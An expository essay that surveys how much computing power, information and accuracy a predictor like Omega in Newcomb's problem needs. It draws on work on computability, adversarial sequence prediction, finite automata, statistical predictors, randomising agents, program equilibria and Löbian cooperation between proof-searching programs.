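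Aaronson thinks the serious obstacle is getting the information. Alice needs Bob's program and his exact state, and in his essay Aaronson considers only whether physics lets her have them. Anyone with access to a digital computer can copy its memory, but a brain might be harder to copy. Under the No-Cloning Theorem of quantum mechanics, no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If Bob's choice depends on microscopic quantum details in his brain, Alice may be unable to learn them without disturbing them, however powerful her computer is. Aaronson regards it as an open scientific question whether human choices depend on such details.

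He also thinks it matters little that Alice has to keep her prediction from Bob. She can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he has acted, which would shake his view of himself about as much as hearing it beforehand. Newcomb's opaque box works the same way, because its contents reveal the prediction once the agent opens it.

### Predicting faster than the agent acts

Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, require a predictor to reach its answer in less time than the computation it predicts. They show that every universal predictor is "too slow" for some tasks, including predicting those of its own actions that it already performs as efficiently as possible. For any output a universal computer can produce, one of its programs produces that output in the fewest steps. To predict that program, the computer would need another program that gives the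 same output in fewer steps, and none exists.

They go too far in suggesting that algorithmic prediction is therefore impossible even in a deterministic universe with computable laws. Newcomb's predictor has to finish before the agent chooses, but it can use more steps than she does if it starts a day early or runs on a faster machine. The result matters more if the predictor and the agent start at the same moment on equally fast computers. The predictor then has to work out her choice in fewer steps than she takes to make it, and it may not find a way to do so if she deliberates with no wasted steps.

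Calude and his co-authors connect their result with a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that no "mischievous person" who would defy its predictions will ever learn it. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people don't deliberately do the opposite of what they want. The agent who wants only money is an example of someone who wouldn't.

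Physics also limits how far a race between simulators can go. Calude and colleagues cite a bound under which a computation of *n* steps using energy E takes at least *n*² × *h*/(2πE), where *h* is Planck's constant. With the same energy, 40 times as many steps would take at least 1,600 times as long. They conclude that computations of more than 10³⁰ steps are infeasible. If Omega and an agent who starts with 10¹² steps keep increasing their computing budgets to simulate each other, the tenth simulation needs more than 10³⁰ steps.

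### Learning from behaviour alone

A predictor without the agent's program has to infer what she will do from what she has done. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), treats this as the problem of continuing an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. In Newcomb's problem, the sequence could record the choices of an agent who faces the boxes repeatedly, with 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. Before each round, the predictor sees all her earlier choices and predicts the next one. It has learned to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time or memory and asks how long its program has to be.

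He measures the complexity of a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. If an agent makes a million patternless choices and then takes both boxes forever, a program that always predicts "two boxes" will be right from then on. But every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong. A program can generate one by running the predictor on an empty history and writing the opposite of its prediction, then running it on that one-symbol history and writing the opposite again, and so on. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

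Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The sequence that always defeats it must then have complexity greater than *n*. Since the predictor is at most slightly simpler than that sequence, the predictor's complexity must be at least about *n*. Legg also shows that little more than *n* bits is enough. The predictor can run all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and discard those whose output disagrees with the sequence so far. Some programs will get stuck, so the predictor stores the number that never do and uses that number to decide how long to wait.

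A predictor that must predict every agent up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, but a predictor of one particular agent may be much simpler. Most of the difficulty comes from sequences of choices that take an enormous time to generate. If an agent needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach her *n*th choice, Legg describes a single short program that will learn to predict her, however complex she is. After *n* rounds, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, in a fixed order, and predicts her next choice using the first program that reproduces her choices so far.

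The short program is slow. It has almost 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs to run, so one prediction can take about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps, which is 4 trillion after 20 rounds and more than 10³⁰ after 49. A predictor that uses proofs to decide how long to wait also needs suitable axioms. Zimmermann and Cremers find in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* that weak axioms are enough if the agent's running time stays in step with the number of rounds.

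### Agents who learn to evade

Legg's sequences don't react to the predictor, but those in Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* do. In each round of Hibbard's game, a predictor and an "evader" choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the symbols match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both see all the earlier rounds, and the evader can learn how the predictor works and anticipate its next choice.

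A predictor that reverses its output becomes an evader, so an advantage in computing power helps an evader as much as it helps a predictor. Hibbard, who calls the game an arms race in computing resources, proves that for any computable time limit, some predictor learns to predict every evader that runs within the limit. He also proves that some evader learns to evade every predictor that runs within it. Both work much like Legg's short program, running all possible opponents up to a certain length and using the first that fits the record of play.

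This method needs vastly more computing power than the evader uses. Suppose she takes fewer than *n*² steps to reach her *n*th choice. After 40 rounds, she needs fewer than 1,681 steps to reach her 41st choice. A predictor with her program could simulate her in about 18,000 steps, by the same calculation as before. Hibbard's predictor, which has to try every program of up to 40 bits, may need almost 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. That figure is for one very general method, and a predictor that already knows something about the evader could need far fewer steps.

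Hibbard also ran the game on a computer with players who used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and kept them. Hibbard reads this as evidence that the arms race also occurs with modest resources, but the rules made this outcome likely because they gave more memory to whoever was ahead. When he made the players choose at random more often, neither could keep everything.

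An evader who chooses by truly random coin flips wins half the rounds against any predictor. Hibbard notes that pseudo-random choices, which a program computes from a short random starting value, offer no such protection against a predictor with a large enough advantage. The size of the advantage needed depends partly on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

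Matching pennies has the same rules as Hibbard's game. Budinich and Fortnow, in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), show that players with limited computing time can play *n* rounds almost as safely as if they flipped a coin each round, while using far fewer than *n* flips, if and only if one-way functions exist. The number of flips could be about the square root of *n*, for example, so a million rounds would take about a thousand. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient player can gain a noticeable advantage over an opponent with too few coin flips for the number of rounds, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). So a predictor with somewhat more computing time than the agent may still do no better than chance if the agent has a few secret coin flips and a good way of generating many unpredictable choices from them.

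### How large an automaton has to be

Game theorists have worked out the required advantage most exactly for finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory. In *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, Neyman asks how much "smarter" a player must be to predict an opponent effectively. Effective prediction means that, whatever the payoffs, the player can very probably make the best reply in most rounds. The agent's automaton has *k* states and the predictor's has *m*. The agent can pick hers at random from all automata with *k* states, and the predictor doesn't know which one she picked.

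A predictor that is only polynomially larger than the agent has almost no advantage when both are large enough. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that if one player has *k* states and the other has *m* = *k*³, for example, the average result of a repeated zero-sum game approaches that of a single round between equals as *k* grows. In matching pennies, each side then wins about half the time. A predictor with a billion states may therefore have little advantage over an agent with a thousand.

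Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find that the predictor needs about 2ᵏ states to predict an agent with *k* states when both sides have two options. With more options, the base is the number of options on the side that has fewer. Neyman had already shown that for large *k*, a predictor with more than 2.001ᵏ states wins almost every round of matching pennies. Neyman and Spencer add that performance doesn't change abruptly at 2ᵏ, since a predictor with 1.999ᵏ states still comes close to that result. If the base is substantially smaller, the predictor falls short in some games even as *k* grows. How well the predictor can do when its number of states is between polynomial and exponential in *k* is an open problem.

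The number is so large because the predictor in the proof finds a match by chance. It stores a list of random strings of moves, each a little longer than *k*, and plays them one after another until one matches nearly all of the agent's moves. A string of about *k* moves has roughly a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of doing this, so the predictor needs about 2ᵏ strings. The agent has only *k* states, so in more than *k* moves she must return to a state she was in before. If the predictor then repeats the moves it made between those two points, she repeats hers, and the match continues forever.

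The predictor works by trial and error only because it doesn't know which automaton it faces. If it did, *k* states would be enough, because it could copy the agent's automaton, track her state and play the move she was about to make. For an agent with 100 states, knowing her program reduces the requirement from about 10³⁰ states to 100, which supports Aaronson's emphasis on information.

The predictor is smaller than its number of states suggests. It needs only 100 bits of memory to record which of 2¹⁰⁰ states it is in, compared with 7 bits for the agent. A predictor of this kind also needs a long record to learn from. Neyman and Spencer cite a result that a sufficiently large automaton can predict one with *k* states if the number of rounds grows faster than *k* log *k*, which is about 10,000 when *k* is 1,000. Neyman conjectured that if the number of rounds grows more slowly than this,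 even unlimited size doesn't help.

The predictor's task is easier in Newcomb's problem than in these games. An evader gains whenever the prediction is wrong, so she chooses the automaton that is hardest to predict. An agent who takes one box gets the million only if Omega predicts her correctly, so she has no reason to make herself hard to predict. The exponential requirements apply to a predictor that must beat every opponent of a given size without knowing her program, and Omega may never meet the opponents that are hard to predict.

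The table gives the predictor's requirements, leaving out constants, for an agent who takes *T* steps, has *k* states or generates a sequence of complexity *n*.

| Resource | What the predictor needs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Time, on the same kind of machine | Slightly more than T steps | Has the agent's program, starting state and inputs, and runs the program directly |
| Time, on a universal machine | About T × log₂ T steps | Has the same information; multi-tape Turing machines (Arora and Barak) |
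| Memory | A constant factor more than the agent | Has the same information (Arora and Barak) |
| Program length | About *n* bits | Sees only behaviour; must eventually predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*; unlimited time (Legg) |
| Time, without the program | Enough to run all possible opponents, a number that doubles every round | Sees only behaviour; must eventually predict every evader within a time limit; sufficient but perhaps not necessary (Hibbard) |
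| Automaton states | About 2ᵏ | Doesn't know which automaton it faces; two options; many rounds; large *k* (Neyman and Spencer) |
| Observed rounds | More than about *k* log *k* | Doesn't know which automaton it faces; has a very large automaton of its own (Neyman and Spencer) |

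## Can a predictor weaker than the agent still be accurate enough?

Omega needs far less power if it can make some mistakes than if it must follow every agent's reasoning to the end. How many mistakes it can make depends on the agent's decision theory. Omega's accuracy matters only if the agent follows EDT, which recommends taking one box when Omega is accurate enough. CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate Omega is.

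### Barely better than a coin

Suppose Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*p*. Two-boxing is worth a certain $1,000 plus the million if Omega is wrong, which comes to $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*). One-boxing is worth more when

*p* > (1,000,000 + 1,000) / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

Omega reaches this threshold by getting 1,001 predictions right out of 2,000, while guessing by coin flip would get about 1,000. The threshold rises with the sum in the transparent box. If that box held $100,000, Omega would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

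Omega needs hardly any power to predict with an accuracy just above 0.5005. Convincing the agent that Omega is this accurate may be harder, because she would need a record of nearly four million predictions to distinguish them from coin flips with 95% confidence.

Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, even though the expected payoff under EDT is then $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take only one. He also points out that recent writers often use a predictor that is right only 90% of the time.

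Overall accuracy is a poor measure of Omega's skill, though. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction to the problem was that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two boxes. That predictor would need no computing power and no information about anyone. But it would be wrong about every one-boxer, and the opaque box would always be empty, so EDT would give no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

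EDT recommends one-boxing if the average of Omega's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers exceeds 0.5005, as David Lewis noted. The predictor that always predicts two-boxing has accuracies of 0 and 1, which average exactly 0.5. Accuracies of 0.2 for one-boxers and 0.9 for two-boxers are enough, since one-boxing is then worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Neal wonders whether people who accept EDT would really give up a visible $1,000 in that case, when they expect an 80% chance of getting nothing.

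### A predictor that counts people

Neal's own predictor relies on the fact that groups of people differ in almost everything they do. Philosophy students probably go to the cinema more or less often than other people, and it would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else. The predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as age, school grades and place of birth, and perhaps crude measurements, such as height and brain volume. One category might contain people born in North America who are under 180 cm tall, have never taken a philosophy course and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no attributes like these make 16 categories. For each category, the predictor needs the share of the population that belongs to it and the share of its members who take one box.

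The obvious rule is to predict that each person will do what most people in their category do. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. The rule correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor has to randomize. It can predict "one box" for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of people in the large one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is the highest equal accuracy this population allows.

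In two other invented populations, the highest accuracies a predictor can reach equally on one-boxers and two-boxers are 70.7% and 94.1%. In the second population, all the one-boxers belong to a category containing a tenth of the people, and they make up 40% of that category. To reach 94.1%, the predictor has to predict one-boxing for 94.1% of the category, even though most of its members take both boxes.

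Nobody has collected the real proportions, so these numbers only illustrate what such a predictor could do if categories differed this much. Getting the data would take some deceit, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. Neal's predictor therefore tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem and that its accuracy is, say, 80%, and it bribes others to vouch for this. If the sample's choices show that it can't reach 80%, it tries lower figures on new people until it finds one it can truthfully announce. Neal concedes that there might be no such figure above 50.05%, but he thinks that unlikely.

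Once it has the data, the predictor only has to find the participant's category, look up a probability and draw a random number, which a pocket calculator could do. Gathering the data is harder. Twenty yes-or-no attributes make over a million categories, and counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of participants. The predictor needs fewer participants if it assumes that the attributes and the choice affect one another only in pairs, which leaves 231 numbers to estimate. That assumption will be somewhat wrong, but the predictor can still use the estimates to group people into a few broader categories and then count choices in those.

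The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closest to testing this in an experiment they reported in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice. The transparent box held 20 points and the opaque one supposedly held 250 or nothing. They also said that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. There was no such program, but 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

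With those payoffs the threshold is 0.54, which the rule would have easily exceeded. However, the rule was chosen and scored on the same 40 people, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The stakes were only about a dollar, and the participants had little time to think. The result makes moderate accuracy plausible for quick, low-stakes choices, but it is weak evidence about someone who deliberates at length over a million dollars.

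Neal still thinks an accuracy like 99.99% would require a detailed simulation, because some participants' choices may depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. A participant facing such a predictor could no longer be sure that she wasn't the simulation.

### What the participant may know

A follower of EDT shouldn't simply adopt the predictor's published accuracy. She has to use her own probabilities, which take account of everything she knows, including her past and how her deliberation is going. That is why Neal requires that nothing she knows should alter her estimate of R, the predictor's accuracy, given either choice. If B is everything she knows, this independence condition is

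Pr(correct | one box, B) = Pr(correct | two boxes, B) = R.

Her choice can give her evidence about a prediction based on her height and schooling because she doesn't know how people in her category tend to choose. If she takes one box, that is some evidence that people like her tend to do the same, and the predictor has already counted how many of them do.

This evidence disappears if she knows too much, even if she doesn't know the actual prediction. In the population with an equal accuracy of 77%, suppose she knows that she belongs to the large category and that the predictor predicts one-boxing for 13.9% of its members. The chance that the box is full is 13.9% whichever choice she makes. One-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

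Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing, unintentionally supply an example in a story about a game show. An oracle with 99% accuracy asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that it would be empty, and that one-boxing would get her nothing, because she knew that her classmates overwhelmingly favoured two boxes. In Neal's variation, she has only just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard her classmates' views. She can't work out the prediction, but she may doubt that 99% accuracy for philosophy students applies to someone with her background.

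If she doesn't know her category, the condition holds exactly, even if she knows every proportion the predictor uses. It also holds if she knows her category but has no information that distinguishes it from the others. Neal calculated what happens between these cases and the one in which she knows too much. The calculation assumes a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall and a participant who starts out with no idea how often people in each category take one box. If there are two categories and she knows that hers contains 20% of people, she should put the chance that the prediction is right at about 63%.

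Private knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the predictor's two categories are equally large, but the agent knows something about herself that the predictor doesn't, such as that she developed a headache while deliberating. If 20% of people share this trait, she should lower her estimate to about 56%, and people without the trait should raise theirs to about 73%.

These estimates remain above 50.05%, so EDT still favours one-boxing. In Neal's most lopsided example, the participant belongs to a small category and expects two-boxing to be common. The prediction then has a 76.9% chance of being right if she takes one box, but only a 28.7% chance if she takes both. This violates the condition, yet her expected payoff is $769,000 from one-boxing and $714,000 from two-boxing. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary to make EDT and CDT disagree.

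Real participants know far more about themselves than any calculation can include. One might think of an argument for two-boxing so clever that she doubts anyone else in her category has found it. The predictor can make such doubts less reasonable by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that her peculiarities may be common among the people it compares her with. Neal accepts that whether the condition would hold in practice is an empirical question, and claims only that it is easy to imagine a case in which it does.

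### Accurate about most people and wrong about some

A predictor can be accurate over a whole population and still always be wrong about some agents. Suppose Omega predicts 95% of agents with 90% accuracy, while the other 5% can compute its prediction and always do the opposite, even when that loses them money. Omega's overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

The 85.5% figure doesn't describe any agent in the population. Omega is right about an ordinary agent 90% of the time, so EDT values taking one box at $900,000 and taking two at $101,000. Omega is never right about an agent who can compute the prediction and defy it. An outsider who saw only the record could not distinguish this population from one in which Omega is right about each agent 85.5% of the time.

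The more accurate Omega is overall, the smaller any group of agents that always proves it wrong must be. If Omega is right 99.99% of the time, at most one agent in 10,000 can belong to such a group. If it is right 77% of the time, almost a quarter of the population could. Neal similarly argues that a participant facing a predictor with 90% accuracy could suppose that she belongs to an unusual minority of less than 10%. An agent therefore has less reason to think that a less accurate predictor's record applies to her.

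A powerful agent may be unable to defeat a statistical predictor. Duplicating its prediction takes very little computing power, but she would need its table of proportions, which comes from survey data that she can't obtain by reasoning alone. Even with the table, someone in the large category would know only that the predictor will predict "one box" 13.9% of the time, because each prediction depends on a random number that she can't reproduce. In the small category the prediction is always "one box", so a member with the table could make it wrong by taking both boxes. Secret data and a few random draws can thus protect a weak predictor from a much stronger agent, though the randomness also limits how accurate the predictor can be.

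An agent would have better evidence if the record were her own. Leslie (1991) imagines having faced the boxes 20,000 times, choosing at the last moment and "often as randomly as I could". Each time, a note in the opaque box had correctly stated his choice, so he could hardly suppose that he belonged to some unpredictable minority. But this predictor is far from weak, since it foresees even his attempts to be random. The story also breaks one of Neal's other conditions. Neal probably has to limit each person to a single turn, because a participant who expects to play again has a reason to build a reputation as a one-boxer.

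### Agents who toss a coin

The agent, like Omega, can use randomness to avoid being predicted. Suppose she lets a device that nobody can predict choose for her, with probability 0.51 of taking one box and 0.49 of taking both. Even if Omega knows her plan, it can't know what the device will do, so her payoff depends on how Omega treats people who randomise.

Suppose an agent takes one box with probability 0.51 and both boxes with probability 0.49. If Omega predicts her more likely choice, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and she expects 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,490, which is $490 more than she would get by always taking one box. If Omega instead predicts with an independent random toss that has the same odds, the opaque box is full with probability 0.51, and she expects $510,000 from it plus $490 from the transparent box, or $510,490. If Omega leaves the opaque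 box empty for anyone who randomises, she expects only the $490.

| Omega's rule | Chance that the box is full | Agent's expected payoff | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the likelier act | 100% | $1,000,490 | 51% |
| Sample an independent toss | 51% | $510,490 | 50.02% |
| Leave the box empty for randomisers | 0% | $490 | 49% |

Nozick stipulates the last rule, whose row counts an empty box as a prediction of two-boxing. Aaronson has proposed filling the box with the same probability as the agent takes one box. EDT and CDT still disagree under that rule, because EDT recommends one-boxing with probability 1 and CDT with probability 0. If Omega instead predicts whichever act is more likely, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above one half, which earns her almost $1,000,500 on average.

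Neal finds Nozick's rule that Omega leaves the box empty if it predicts the agent will randomise unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. The rule also requires Omega to detect that the agent will randomise, which a predictor that knows only her age and schooling can't do. She can even randomise in her head, for instance by taking one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. Until she adds them up, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss to her and to a weak predictor. A predictor that can simulate her, or that has her phone number and knows her plan, could predict her choice in the ordinary way.

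The independence condition can also fail when participants choose by coin. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can always tell which half someone belongs to, and predicts their likelier act, is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that it predicted one box, so the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. For such cases, Neal suggests a weaker condition, which requires only that her overall chance of being predicted correctly, before she knows how the coin will land, equal R. This condition holds here, at 0.8, but it doesn't give her a reason to follow the coin. She knows that the million is in the box, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes however the coin lands.

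An Omega that can simulate the agent but not her coin could run several simulations, each with its own random toss, and go by the majority. Neal considers the case of three simulations. From an outside observer's point of view, the best plan is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This gains an average of 17 cents from the transparent box and loses an average of 8 cents from the opaque box. The loss is smaller because Omega leaves the opaque box empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes, which happens about once in 12 million times. The expected payoff is $1,000,000.08.

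The more simulations Omega runs, the more often it predicts the agent's likelier act. For the agent who takes one box with probability 0.51, a single simulation gives an expected payoff of $510,490 and three give about $515,500. With 10,001 simulations, a majority of them take one box about 98% of the time, and her expected payoff rises to about $978,000. Even with this extra computing power, Omega can't predict her toss, so its accuracy never exceeds 51%.

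## What happens when predictor and agent are equally powerful?

A matched predictor has about the same resources as the agent, so the agent can put as much work into predicting it as it puts into predicting her. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who says that a universal Turing machine can predict the other players in a game perfectly, but can't "simultaneously participate in the action of the game" if they are predicting it too.

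### When both run out of time

Suppose Omega and the agent have 1,000 steps each, each tries to simulate the other, and simulating one step takes two. Omega goes first. Its 1,000 steps cover 500 of the agent's, which cover 250 of Omega's, and so on until the ninth simulation runs for a single step. Omega then runs out of steps before any of the simulations reaches a choice. The agent has the same problem on her turn, because her 1,000 steps cover only 500 of Omega's. Doubling both budgets would add a tenth simulation and still produce no answer.

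Omega can simulate the agent's whole decision if she chooses within 500 steps. With equal budgets, she therefore controls whether Omega can predict her by simulation.

If the agent is still calculating when Omega's time is up, the outcome depends on Omega's default prediction, which could be that she will take both boxes or that she will take only one.

| Agent | Omega assumes two-boxing | Omega assumes one-boxing |
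|---|---|---|
| Quickly takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Quickly takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Runs out the clock, then takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Runs out the clock, then takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The quick agents get the same amount in both columns because Omega never has to apply its rule to them. The agent who deliberates until time runs out and then takes both boxes gets either $999,000 less or $1,000 more than the quick one-boxer.

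Omega could also decide at random, filling the box for an unfinished agent with probability *q*. Running out the clock and taking both boxes then earns $1,000 + $1,000,000*q* on average, which exceeds $1,000,000 only if *q* is greater than 0.999. So if Omega leaves the box empty for even two in every thousand unfinished agents, quick one-boxing earns more.

If Omega is only as powerful as the agent, Newcomb's problem is incomplete without a rule for whether Omega predicts one-boxing or two-boxing when it runs out of time. Calling Omega "highly accurate" doesn't settle which rule it uses. Under either rule, Omega is right about every agent who finishes early, and whether it is right about the others depends on what they do when their own time runs out.

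Researchers who study programs that read each other's code face a similar choice. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes either that every program halts or that a program which never halts counts as having chosen some default act. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined when a program never halts. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the podcast host Daniel Filan recalls entering a tournament whose organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long. The theory of computation gives no reason to prefer one of these conventions. The limited predictor problem (LPP) uses the rule in the table's first column.

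### Programs that read each other

These researchers study games closely related to Newcomb's problem, most of them based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In Oesterheld's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the program version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

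This becomes Newcomb's problem if Omega cooperates by filling the box and the agent cooperates by taking only that box. Omega has no interest of its own in the money, so its program is fixed in advance to try to do whatever the agent does.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate without simulating each other because they only compare their code, which takes hardly any time. An Omega built on this idea would fill the box only for agents whose code exactly matched that of a known one-boxer. It would need very little computing power and would never be wrong about that one program. But it would leave the box empty for a one-boxer whose code differed only by an extra space.

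### Stopping at random

A small change to the two programs that simulate each other forever gives a more robust program. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) describes a program that cooperates with some small probability ε without running its opponent's program. Otherwise it runs that program and copies the result.

In Newcomb's problem, Omega would fill the box immediately with probability ε, and otherwise run the agent's program and fill the box if the agent takes one box. The agent would take one box immediately with probability ε, and otherwise run Omega's program, taking one box if Omega fills the box and both if it doesn't. The programs may call each other many times, but eventually one of them fills the box or takes one box without running the other. Every earlier call then also ends in filling the box or taking one box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The chain of calls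 ends even if only one of the two programs stops at random.

With ε = 0.01, the average chain contains 99 simulations, and about one chain in 23,000 contains more than 1,000. These lengths are manageable if each program can run the other directly. If simulating a step takes two steps, as in the earlier example, the number of steps doubles at every level and 99 levels are infeasible. Omega can shorten the chains by choosing a larger ε. With ε = 0.5, only about one chain in 500 reaches a ninth simulation.

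An agent who always takes both boxes finds the million with probability ε, so her expected payoff rises with ε, from $11,000 when ε is 0.01 to $501,000 when it is 0.5. She expects less than the one-boxer's $1,000,000 as long as ε is below 0.999. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding limit is 2/3.

An agent who runs this Omega and then does the opposite gains little. Her simulation draws its own random numbers, so it shows her what Omega might have done, and the real Omega may have done something else. If *f* is the chance that Omega fills the box, she takes one box with probability 1 − *f*, and

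*f* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *f*), so *f* = 1/(2 − ε).

When ε = 0.01, the box is full about 50.25% of the time. Omega predicts the agent correctly about half the time, and she averages about $503,000. She wants to prove Omega wrong every time, but she can't because Omega uses private random numbers.

Filan objects that much of this computation seems wasteful, since two such programs call each other about 1/ε times without gaining any information along the way. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a program could first analyse the code, detect that a long series of copying steps will pass the default up unchanged, and skip them.

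The method also fails if Omega uses a larger sample. Neal's Omega runs three simulations of the agent and predicts the majority choice. If the agent simulates Omega in turn and ε = 0.01, each run of Omega leads to an average of 2.94 more. The simulations multiply faster than random stopping can end them, so the process has about a 99% chance of never finishing.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making every branch stop at the same depth. Their program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the position of the first number below ε determines how deep the simulations go. The program passes the same list to every simulation, with at least the first number removed, so they all reach the stopping point together. They prove that such programs halt against each other with probability 1. Halting may still take too long, since a tree 99 levels deep in which every Omega runs three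 simulations has more than 10²³ branches. Omega would have to store and reuse results.

What such programs can achieve depends on whether the players share a list. If all players read the same public list, their programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the others could hold her to. If each player has a private list, the programs cannot sustain some of these combinations. One reason, Oesterheld explains in the interview, is that a player can defect rarely and at random, and the others' simulations, which use different random numbers, will seldom show her defecting when she really does.

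In Newcomb's problem, this loophole is worth little. Suppose the agent uses a private die to take both boxes once in 1,000 times, and Omega simulates her once with its own die. On average, she gains $1 from the transparent box and loses about $1,000 from the opaque one.

### Proving instead of running

Two equal programs can also predict each other by proving theorems about each other's code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of fewer than *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected each program to wait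 for the other until both searches failed.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless even when P is an unsolved conjecture, yet the system can prove the implication only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

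With the labels changed, two FairBots become a matched Omega and agent:

1. Omega fills the box if it finds a proof of fewer than *k* characters that the agent takes one box. Otherwise it leaves the box empty.
2. The agent takes one box if she finds a proof of fewer than *k* characters that Omega fills the box. Otherwise she takes both.
3. Let P be the statement that Omega fills the box and the agent takes one. A short enough proof of P would give each of them the proof it is looking for, and P would then be true.
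4. Anyone can prove step 3 by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, P itself is then provable, so both searches succeed and the agent gets $1,000,000.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it doesn't apply directly to a program that stops searching after *k* characters. Critch proves a version that applies to such programs. The proof they need to find has to refer to *k*, but writing *k* down takes only about log *k* characters, so as *k* grows, the limit grows much faster than the proof. The two programs can be different and have different limits, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, has a limit above some threshold, and searches longer proofs when the other program is longer.

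Critch limits the length of proofs but not the time spent finding them. A program that tried every text of *k* characters would need an astronomical number of steps, so his theorem doesn't show that two ordinary computers with equal running times would succeed. They could succeed if their programmers gave them the outline of the argument. Oesterheld also questions how many real programs anyone can prove things about, and Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as a hard case.

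The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Suppose Omega instead leaves the box empty if it proves that the agent takes both boxes, and otherwise fills it. The agent takes both if she proves that the box is empty, and otherwise takes one. Löb's theorem applies as before, but now Omega proves that she takes both boxes and she proves that the box is empty, so she gets $1,000. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The agent ends up with less money than before, even though Omega's timeout rule is now more favorable to her, because Omega assumes one-boxing when it finds no proof.

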